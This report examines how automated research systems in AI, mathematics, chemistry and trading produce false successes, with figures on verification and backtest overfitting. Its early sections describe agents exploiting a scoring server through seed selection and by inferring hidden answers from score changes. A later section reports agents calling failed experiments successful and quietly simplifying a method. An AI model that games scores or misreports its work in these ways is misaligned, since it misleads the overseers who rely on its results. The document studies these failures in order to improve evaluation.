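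PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

where w is the weak model's accuracy, c is the accuracy that the strong model reaches with correct labels, and s is what it reaches under the method being tested. If w is 60% and c is 80%, for example, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents could score their attempts without limit, which helped them but, as the team acknowledges, turned the test set into a validation set. Some of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 therefore probably comes from the search fitting that test set.

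The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the most extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting points, kept the one that scored best by chance, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Others worked out some of the hidden answers from small changes in their scores. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the weak model. On coding problems, agents also bypassed the weak model by running the programs to see whether they worked.

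None of the authors had predicted these exploits, although they had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to cheating. When the authors patched the environment, the agents found new exploits. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under more practical limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same exploits again.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries. It recommends that people inspect the methods as well as the results. Scores on new data would not have been enough to catch every shortcut. Wen and colleagues found that some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on test questions from a different source or level of difficulty, because the same patterns held there.

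Moving the score out of the agent's reach is still worthwhile. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) finds that when agents write their own tests, their scores can stay nearly perfect while their performance in real use falls. Weaker agents tended to damage skills they already had while passing easy tests they had written. Stronger agents were more stable but still misjudged the conditions they would meet in use. The paper concludes that at least one signal for accepting a change must lie outside the agent's control. This condition is not sufficient, because Anthropic's agents exploited the score even though they had no control over the scoring server.

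The team applied the two best legitimate methods to mathematics and coding, adjusting only their settings, with uneven results. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

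The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the best method, which had scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal they extracted from the larger model was too weak, since they tried only one simple way to extract it. One attempt is not enough to distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the method works only on the small models on which the agents developed it.

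In Prime Intellect's contest, weaker models missed successes because they took a crash as proof that an idea was bad. Notes by Wen and colleagues also suggest a remedy for this. In early trials, they saw better results from agents that could read the training logs, fix the fault and try again than from a search guided by scores alone, though they did not test this at full scale.

### A stricter design

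A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, changed much of this arrangement. Agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and never saw the test questions. The score was the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement achieved on each of three to five benchmarks. A method that achieved 0.9 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third would therefore score 0, whereas an arithmetic mean would give it 0.6.

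The agents also had to write a short paper about each method before seeing any results, and could not revise it afterwards. A monitor then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts and compared it with the paper. The evaluator scored only methods that passed this check, so the monitor reviewed the many that went on to score badly as well as the successful ones. But the monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, and might share their blind spots.

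For all ten behaviours, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents' best methods did better on all seven behaviours that the researchers' ideas covered. They warn that this comparison was not fair, because the researchers could not refine their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

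## Field evidence from automated science

Luo, Sun and their colleagues could count mistakes because they had built the tests themselves. Scientists who use an automated system to study an open question have no known answers to check its results against. Outsiders can still learn a good deal if the scientists publish how many attempts the system made and what happened to them at each stage.

### 700 open problems

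The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a public website. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on all 700 questions the site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the count at each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
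| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers flagged by the automatic verifier | 212 |
| Flagged answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |

Aletheia's verifier reads proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. When it finds a critical flaw, the system writes a new solution, and it stops when the verifier accepts one or when it reaches a limit on model calls, according to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, a summary of the method. Repeated attempts give the verifier more chances to accept a bad answer. If a verifier wrongly accepts 3% of bad answers, and the system submits ten bad answers to the same problem, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one is 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%.

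Of the 200 answers that people could grade, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. In many of these cases, Aletheia had misinterpreted a technical term because nobody had given it the website's definitions. In total, 187 of the 200 answers (93.5%) were false successes.

Several of the 13 good answers were to problems that somebody had already solved. Nine of Aletheia's solutions looked new before the team searched the literature thoroughly. The first version of the paper, in late January 2026, counted five as new, and a revision a week later counted four. The team's experts thought none of the five would make a research paper on its own, although one led to a paper written with human mathematicians. Checking what each question meant and whether anyone had answered it took longer than any other step.

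The mathematicians graded only the flagged answers, because a small team could not have evaluated all 700. Verification bias therefore applies in full, and nobody can calculate how many good answers the verifier rejected. The flag saved work, but a flagged answer was at most 3.3 times as likely to be good as one picked at random from the 700, and it was that much likelier only if the other 488 problems produced no good answers.

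Feng and colleagues list six other Erdős problems that other AI systems solved at about the same time, none of them among the 13. This is only indirect evidence of what the funnel missed, because Aletheia may never have written a good answer to any of the six. Grading a random 50 of the 488 would have added about a quarter to the graders' work. If the verifier had discarded 13 good answers, as many as people found among the flagged ones, the sample would have had about a 75% chance of including at least one.

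Human graders may also have rejected good answers later. Most of the first graders were not experts in the relevant field, and they worked quickly to cut the 212 answers to 27 for the specialists. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the judgements noisier.

They published the full figures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. In their view, claims that AI is accelerating science usually rest on cases where it worked and leave out the time people spend checking wrong answers and searching for earlier solutions.

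### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. It would have rejected the 137 flawed answers. In Bayes' rule, this reduces the false-positive rate f to practically zero, so every flagged proof is valid, however rare valid proofs are.

The 50 answers to unintended questions were valid, so they could have passed a proof checker. If a system could translate all 63 technically correct answers into Lean, a perfect checker would flag them all as successful, even though 79% answer the wrong question. It checks a proof only against a formal statement, so a person has to decide whether that statement captures what the mathematician wanted to know.

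Even experts can find it hard to tell whether a problem is stated as its author intended. Aletheia found a correct solution to a non-trivial version of Erdős problem 75, which the Erdős problems website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside specialists then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), which explains a Lean proof produced by AI, describes the website's wording of that problem as vague and Erdős's intention as unclear. Mathematicians now regard problem 728 as solved, but they reached that view by discussing its meaning and searching for earlier solutions, neither of which Lean can do.

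A proof can also be valid without being new. Aletheia found a counterexample that settled problem 397, and two other AI systems working together independently did the same. The problem later turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

Lean can also increase the number of missed successes. Only a tiny share of published mathematics exists in Lean, so a system may have to formalise a known theorem before using it. A correct argument that the system cannot translate into Lean counts as a failure.

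AI has solved much harder problems since Aletheia's run. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, some of them in theoretical computer science, each with a Lean certificate. The certificates leave no doubt about the proofs, but a list of solved problems can't show how often the same model fails. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) similarly distinguishes fixed sets of problems from the community's wiki of AI work on Erdős problems, which records a mixture of activity.

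*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports how many problems were attempted as well as how many were solved. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems that were open in August 2026, favouring interesting and difficult ones, and five AI systems had to prove or disprove each in Lean on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). This rate can't be compared with Aletheia's 13 in 700, because these problems are harder on average and a Lean proof is a stricter requirement. It is also a minimum, since the model might solve more with a larger budget or without having to formalise its arguments.

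### Three papers chosen from many

Machine learning papers have no equivalent of Lean. In 2025, human peer reviewers at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, assessed papers written by The AI Scientist-v2, one of the systems that Luo and colleagues later tested. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Scientist-v2* that they picked three of about 40 ideas the system proposed. The system then ran each idea several times from different random starting points and wrote a complete paper each time. The researchers read these papers and submitted the best one for each idea, unedited.

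The workshop's reviewers gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and scored the other two too low for acceptance. The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any successful paper, so the organisers never made a final decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) concedes that the organisers could in theory have rejected the high-scoring paper, though they later said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

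Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, argue that the papers would have existed without the human filtering, alongside others and at a greater total cost. This fairly defends the claim that the system can write an acceptable workshop paper. It doesn't show how often the system does so, and Yamada and colleagues state that they were not trying to measure this. Three submissions would have been too few to measure it anyway. The workshop accepted 70% of papers, and three papers that each had a 70% chance would yield one acceptance or none about 22% of the time.

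The accepted paper still had serious faults after review. Yamada and colleagues found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. The paper was about whether networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts, so testing a model that had already seen many of the test items was a poor way to find out. One caption misdescribed a graph, and another graph contradicted the text. The paper also credited the LSTM, a well-known type of network, to a 2016 textbook instead of its inventors.

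The reviewers seem to have missed many of the paper's problems. The paper tested a penalty on sudden changes inside a network, but described it so unclearly that readers could think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states rather than its inputs. One of the two published reviews makes that mistake. Neither mentions the overlapping data, which the team found by examining the code. Lu and colleagues' criteria for choosing the papers included working code that correctly implemented the idea, so even a check of the code before submission did not keep this paper out.

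Lu and colleagues also built an automated reviewer and compared its verdicts with conference decisions. On papers from 2025, it wrongly rejected 17% of those the conference had accepted and wrongly accepted 52% of those it had rejected. An "accept" therefore multiplies the odds that a paper is acceptable by 0.83/0.52, or 1.6. For human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference, the figure was 0.48/0.17, or 2.8. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, is 66% for both. But the automated reviewer rejects few good papers and accepts many bad ones, while the human reviewers did the opposite. If people read only the papers the automated reviewer accepted, they would still see more than half of the bad ones.

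The number of such papers could grow quickly. Jeff Clune, one of the system's creators, told Scientific American that a paper takes about 15 hours and costs around $140 (*An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*). At that price, 43 papers, as many as the whole workshop received, would cost about $6,000.

### Four ideas, one publication

Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe a smaller project in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* and are unusually open about what failed. They had six AI agents generate research ideas from more than 135 machine learning papers. AI reviewers ranked the ideas, and the researchers asked the source papers' authors whether the best ones were feasible. Of the four ideas that went forward, three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as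 first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

The agents often reported success when an experiment had plainly failed. They described an error of exactly zero, or results based on a placeholder reward signal, as "successful hypothesis validation". In one case, the system went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, which made the comparison meaningless. Drafts also used statistically invalid results to claim a "first ever comprehensive assessment". A reviewer who relied on the agents' own summaries would have seen several of these failures reported as successes.

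The agents also changed experiments that proved difficult. One experiment was supposed to combine two complex planning methods, but it had completed only 1% of the training when it ran into time limits. The agent then rewrote the program to use a much simpler method. If that program had scored well, the score would not have measured the original idea.

The idea that succeeded was the easiest to carry out. It involved sampling a model's answers and analysing them, while the other three required training complex models or coordinating several agents. The agents were testing whether inconsistent answers could reveal attempts to trick a model into misbehaving. The method failed, and the published paper explains why. The agents never implemented the three abandoned ideas well enough to find out whether they were good. Weaker models in Prime Intellect's contest lost ideas in much the same way.

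The conference's reviewers could not have learned any of this from the paper alone. Trehan and Chopra had read the failed runs, most of which they had ended themselves, and had toned down the successful paper's claims before submitting it. One of the three AI reviewers found no significant weaknesses and gave the paper the highest score of the four reviewers. The human reviewer rated it a borderline accept.

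### The A-Lab dispute

An earlier case from chemistry shows how much can depend on the definition of success. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) describes A-Lab, a laboratory at Berkeley where robots mixed and heated powders and measured how the products scattered X-rays. An algorithm used each X-ray pattern to classify the synthesis as a success or a failure. After a failure, it adjusted the recipe and tried again.

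Chemistry World reported that the laboratory made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. The laboratory carried out 21 experiments a day, or about six per target, so the algorithm often had several chances to succeed. Human intervention later raised the count to 43.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised concerns soon after publication. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton led a re-examination of all 43 products. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of the products was new. They judged that the algorithm had misidentified most of them and that the few it identified correctly were already known.

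Much of the disagreement concerned disorder in crystals. In a mixed crystal of table salt and potassium chloride, for example, sodium and potassium atoms randomly occupy the same kind of position. A-Lab took its targets from a database that contained only ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions, so an ordered version of a known disordered material looked like a new compound. X-rays may not distinguish the two when the elements have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues thought two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials.

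They also criticised the logic of the test, because an X-ray pattern that fits the target is weak evidence if a mixture of known compounds fits the pattern equally well. A claim of novelty therefore requires ruling out the known alternatives. A scorer that checks only for signs of success will tend to find them, especially over several attempts.

Gerbrand Ceder, a senior researcher behind A-Lab, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* quotes him conceding, about the X-ray diffraction (XRD) analysis, that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement on these samples".

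The journal later published an *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The article's title now ends in "synthesis of inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

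The correction largely settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour, but the two sides still disagree about identification. Independent reviewers checked the new analysis, which gives it some added credibility. However, the critics objected in part that X-ray patterns alone sometimes cannot distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one, and a more careful reading of the same patterns can't fully resolve that. Both re-examinations also concentrated on the claimed successes, so they provide little evidence about whether the algorithm missed compounds that A-Lab had made.

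Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, reports that newer prediction tools still misclassify known disordered materials as new ordered ones.

### Unpublished results and complete logs

Human scientists filter by success too. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, followed 221 survey experiments run through a US National Science Foundation programme. The programme had a record of every experiment, and reviewers had approved every proposal, so poor design probably doesn't explain why some went unpublished. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, which find no clear effect. EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a summary by an association of science editors, gives the rates as about 60% for strong results and 20% for null ones. At those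 rates, if researchers obtained equal numbers of each, three quarters of the published results would be strong.

Journals were only partly responsible. Null results were also 60 percentage points less likely to be written up, so editors never saw most of them. The researchers acted as the scorer by choosing which results to write up.

Automated research could improve on this, because a computer can easily record every attempt. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had an agent run about a hundred experiments on the design of an image-recognition model. Before each experiment, the agent had to write down its reasoning and the exact change it planned. It added the result afterwards, and the entry stayed in the log even if the agent then reversed the change.

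The log, unlike the final model, shows that one early change produced about 80% of the total gain on one of the main benchmarks and that dozens of later attempts achieved little. It also shows that the agent mostly proposed small, safe changes, which Safdar and Saadeldin attribute mainly to the rule of keeping a change only if it immediately improves the score. If an idea needs two steps to improve the score, that rule discards it after the first. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest retesting old decisions when the scale of the problem changes, which requires a record of those decisions. This was a single run of a single agent, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

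A complete log can also help outsiders. In Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, Nihar Shah, who tested AI scientist systems with Luo, proposes that journals and conferences audit the logs and code behind AI-generated papers. His team's experiment supports this, since the AI reviewer found far more faults when it had the logs and code. Journals would also need to ask for the logs of abandoned experiments, or the audit would cover only the run chosen for the paper.

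Even a complete log can be wrong. An engineer writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly left an agent running autoresearch overnight on a rented graphics processor. The agent ran 40 experiments, kept nine, discarded 28 and lost three to crashes. Validation loss fell by 5.9%, and memory use fell from 44 GB to 17 GB. Meanwhile, a linter (a program that tidies up code) changed one of the learning rates from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved its file.

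The agent checked the version history, which contained the value it had chosen, but not the file that actually ran. It never reported a problem, so about four hours of computing went into experiments with the wrong setting. Some of the ideas it discarded in that time might have worked with the right one. When experiments 30 to 38 produced no improvement, the engineer looked through the logs and found the error. If the scores had kept rising, the engineer would have had little reason to look. The engineer now plans to use three lines of code to check before every experiment that nothing has altered the file.

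## Field evidence from trading strategies

A trading strategy is a rule for buying and selling, such as holding a share whenever its average price over the past month is above its average over the past year. Analysts test a rule with a backtest, which simulates the profits and losses it would have made on past prices. A firm can backtest thousands of rules overnight, and its staff examine the few that did best. New prices arrive every day, so the firm can check those rules just by waiting, whereas scientists must arrange a new experiment to check a selected result. This makes trading a good field for studying how flagged results perform later.

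The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's return divided by its risk:

SR = (μ / σ) × √q

Here μ is the average return per period above that of a safe investment such as a government note, σ is the standard deviation of those excess returns, and q is the number of periods in a year. A strategy that beats government notes by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

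Estimates of a strategy's annualized Sharpe ratio are noisy. If the true ratio is zero, estimates from y years of data have a standard deviation of about 1/√y, so the strategy has about a one-in-six chance of scoring above 1 in a single year. Using hourly prices instead of daily ones doesn't help, because only a longer record reduces this noise.

### Impressive backtests from worthless strategies

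Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how easily a search can produce a high Sharpe ratio by luck. Suppose an analyst tries N unrelated strategies, none of which has any real edge, and picks the best. By their approximation, ten strategies tested on one year of prices give an expected winning ratio of 1.57. This is the winner's curse again, but they turned it into a practical rule, the minimum backtest length. It is the number of years of data at which the expected best ratio falls to a chosen level S:

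MinBTL ≈ (M / S)², where M = (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

M approximates the highest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. γ (about 0.577) and e (about 2.718) are constants.

For 45 strategies, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 2.01 and 2.40, so M is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or 2.24. With S = 1, the minimum length is 2.24², or 5 years. An analyst who tries 45 worthless strategies on five years of prices should expect the best one to have a Sharpe ratio of about 1. With two years of prices, 7 strategies are enough to produce the same result. For 700 strategies, as many trials as Karpathy's agent ran in two days, keeping the expected best Sharpe ratio to about 1 would take about ten years of prices. Meeting the minimum doesn't make a backtest safe, since the best of 45 worthless strategies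 still has a Sharpe ratio above 1 on five years of prices in more than 40% of searches.

Bailey and colleagues demonstrated the problem on 1,000 days of randomly generated prices. They searched for the best monthly trading rule by varying the day of purchase, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of the 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. The prices were random, so no rule could have had an edge. Many of the rules overlapped, so the search inflated the best ratio less than a search of 8,800 unrelated strategies would have. A ratio of 1.27 over four years is about what the best of 100 unrelated strategies would reach.

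The strategy with the best backtest can also do worse afterwards than one picked at random. If every strategy's profits had to add up to zero over the whole period, the strategy with the best first half would have the worst second half. Real markets have no such rule, but Bailey and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations where gains and losses slowly faded back towards an average. If real strategies behave this way, investors who pick the best backtest will do worse than if they had ignored the backtests.

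### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and colleagues compare unreported trials to an old swindle. A manager e-mails a forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. The manager then drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats the process with the rest. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row. They can't detect the swindle from their own e-mails, because all the wrong forecasts went to other people.

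Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction that takes the discarded trials into account. It first works out the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce,

SR₀ = √V × M

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, and M is the same function of N as before. It then asks how far the winner exceeds this threshold, given the length of the record:

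DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − a·SR + (k − 1)/4 · SR²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, T is the number of returns, and all the ratios are per period, not per year. The terms a and k are the skewness and kurtosis of the returns, which correct for lopsided returns and occasional extreme gains and losses. A result near 100% means that luck in the search is unlikely to explain the winner.

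Suppose a winning strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily, normally distributed returns, and the ratios of all the trials have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Strategies tried | Best annual ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 94% |
| 100 | 1.27 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 39% |

Every row has the same winning strategy and the same backtest. A reviewer who sees only the winner cannot tell which row applies, because N and V both depend on the discarded trials. Bailey and colleagues write that published backtests almost never report N. They add that large fund companies create a similar problem when they close their worst funds, even if they don't intend to mislead anyone.

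A reviewer who doesn't know how many trials were run can still estimate how many it would take for luck alone to match the winner's result. In this example, that would be expected after about 420 trials. If the team could easily have run that many, its backtest is weak evidence. Even an honest team may find it hard to establish the true number, because near-copies of a strategy count as less than one trial each, and analysts often start from ideas that others have already tested on the same prices.

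### What happened to the winners

Wiecki and colleagues (2016), in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, studied 888 strategies that users had written on Quantopian, a website for designing and testing trading programs. Each had at least six months of data from after the backtest. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, partly because six months is very short. If the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.4, they would explain only about 7% of the variation over six months. More tellingly, the more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest, a pattern that repeated searching would produce but noise in the later period would not.

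Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) examined 215 strategies that investment banks were selling to clients, chosen from a database of about 3,000 because they had enough data. On average, the backtests covered 10.7 years and live trading 4.6 years. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live trading, and that the median strategy lost 73% of its ratio. Only 18 of the 215 did at least as well live as in their backtests, and 65 had a negative ratio.

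The financial crisis of 2008–09 does not seem to explain the drop. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports a median drop of 62% even when comparing only the last three years before launch with the first three years after it. The most complex products also lost about 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones. This pattern fits overfitting better than competition, because a strategy with many adjustable rules gives its designers more chances to fit the past. Competition, in which rivals copy a profitable idea until the profit disappears, should hurt simple strategies more because they are easier to copy.

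In *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, Liu (2026) analysed a larger set of 1,726 products from ten institutions, using data from the asset manager that employs him. Adjusted to the same level of risk, the products returned an average of 4.1% in the twelve months before launch and 1.0% in their first live year. Liu attributes most of the drop to timing. Banks tend to launch a type of strategy after it has done unusually well, and the good conditions then end. Returns fell by roughly four percentage points after launch for the 20% of products launched after the strongest conditions for their type, and rose slightly for the 20% launched after the weakest.

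Liu also found that an extra percentage point of return in the year before launch predicted only 0.14 points more in the year after. Even honest one-year records would predict later returns weakly, because the noise in a one-year Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 1. If the products' true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.4, real differences make up only 0.16/1.16, or 14%, of the variance in measured ratios. The fall in the average return is harder to explain by noise, which would mostly cancel out across so many products unless banks had selected lucky strategies or launched them after lucky periods.

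The data exclude strategies that banks simulated but never launched, so Liu treats the measured drop as a lower bound. The winner's curse suggests that including them would shrink the drop, because the rejected strategies presumably had weaker backtests that owed less to luck.

Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) show a similar drop in performance. InvestmentNews' *Smart-beta funds don't live up to the backtesting* reports on a study by Huang, Song and Xiang of hundreds of strategies sold as ETFs. The strategies beat the market by an average of 2.77% a year before listing and trailed it by 0.44% afterward. The second figure includes fees, which explain part of the difference.

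### Selection or competition?

Academic research can help separate luck from competition because several years usually pass between the end of a study's data and its publication. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 company characteristics that published studies had found to predict stock returns. For most of these characteristics, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the worst. The portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month during the period each original study covered.

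Returns were 26% lower than in the period studied once a study's data ended but before it was published, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that statistical bias could explain, because few investors would have known about a finding before publication. They attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. Consistent with this, trading in the relevant stocks increased after publication, and returns fell most where trading was cheap.

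They also found larger declines for predictors with higher original returns. Competition could explain this, since investors would go after the largest profits first, but the winner's curse would produce the same pattern. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* tried to predict which published strategies would deteriorate most. The year of publication explained 30% of the variance in the decline, which, according to the abstract, both overfitting and competition could account for. The other important variables were directly related to overfitting, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the predictor. The split between overfitting and competition is therefore less certain than the figures of 26% and 32% make it appear.

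The academic predictors lost much less before publication than the bank products lost after launch. Longer records may partly explain the difference. The original studies covered an average of 27 years, compared with 10.7 for the banks' backtests, and the extra years reduce the noise in a Sharpe ratio by more than a third. The comparison is rough because McLean and Pontiff measured returns and the bank study measured Sharpe ratios.

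### Language models that search for strategies

A language-model agent can try dozens of strategies before its user sees any results, which makes unreported trials a bigger problem. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that records every trial and uses the count to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 proposed up to 100 strategies per search for 453 US stocks or 39 exchange-traded funds. Each search used only the earlier data, and Gencay held out the last four or nine years for a final test that included realistic trading costs.

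Gencay also estimated the probability of backtest overfitting. His program divided the search period into 16 blocks and considered every way of choosing eight of them. Each time, it found the strategy that did best on the chosen blocks and checked its rank on the other eight. The estimate is the share of cases in which the winner did no better than the median strategy on the remaining blocks. Like the deflated Sharpe ratio, this estimate requires data on the discarded strategies, but it needs their full return histories.

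Every strategy the models discovered failed the evaluation, while buying and holding the market passed. This is good evidence that the models' best backtests were not trustworthy, but weaker evidence that every strategy was worthless, because modest skill takes years of data to confirm. If a strategy had a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect it about 44% of the time with nine years of data and 26% with four. The models also had to build their strategies from a fixed set of components, so the result is little evidence about agents that can write their own code or bring in new data.

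Correcting for the number of trials does not catch every kind of error. Gencay planted a strategy that used future prices, and its Sharpe ratio of 35 easily passed both statistical tests. The tests check whether a result could be due to luck, and this strategy would have performed well on any part of the data. Gencay therefore excluded components that use future prices from the models' menu instead of telling the models to avoid them.

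A language model can also bring knowledge of the future into a backtest through its training text. If that text includes articles about how much Nvidia's shares rose in 2023, a backtest in which the model trades Nvidia in early 2023 partly tests its memory. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models 2,000 questions about share prices and market events from January 2022 to June 2023. Average accuracy ranged from 85% to 93% across the four kinds of question, including questions about the prices of particular shares on particular days.

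They then ran five published trading agents, all based on GPT-4o, on the same group of US stocks in two half-year periods, one in 2021 and one in late 2024, about a year after the model's training data ended. The market rose by between 13% and 14% in both. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period, and their returns were 50% to 72% lower. But Sharpe ratios over half a year are very noisy, and five agents that share one model and one market aren't five independent tests. The agents' designers may also have tuned them on earlier markets, which would cause a drop even if the model had memorized nothing.

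To test memory more directly, Li and colleagues altered the information given to the agents, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing recent prices with random ones. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Some of the changes may not have justified a new prediction, but the high share suggests that the agents often ignored the information.

*DatedGPT* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it holds the trading period fixed and varies the models' training data. It compares models trained only on text written before a given date with versions also trained on later text. Access to future information raised one model's Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 and another's from 0.86 to 1.46, but did not help a weak third family. These gains are mostly smaller than the drops Li and colleagues measured. The DatedGPT models were each trained on only about 100 billion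 tokens, far fewer than a leading model, and probably retained less information about individual shares.

Waiting for new prices avoids this leak, but even a year of them gives only a rough estimate. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a faster method that hides company names and dates so that a model cannot easily recall the answer. Much published work still lacks basic safeguards. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), an audit of 91 papers on trading with language models, lists three of the problems in its title. If the training cut-off is unknown, readers cannot tell which part of a backtest the model might have remembered. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark that excludes knowledge of the future, concludes that the agents earn returns from exposure to the market as a whole ("beta") but not the returns beyond that ("alpha")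 that investors take as a sign of skill.

### Knight Capital's unread e-mails

Trading also provides a well-documented case of a warning in records that nobody was assigned to read. On 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. The SEC, the US market regulator, set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

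Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. On the eighth server, the switch still started Power Peg. Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and had never retested the function, so it kept sending orders. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

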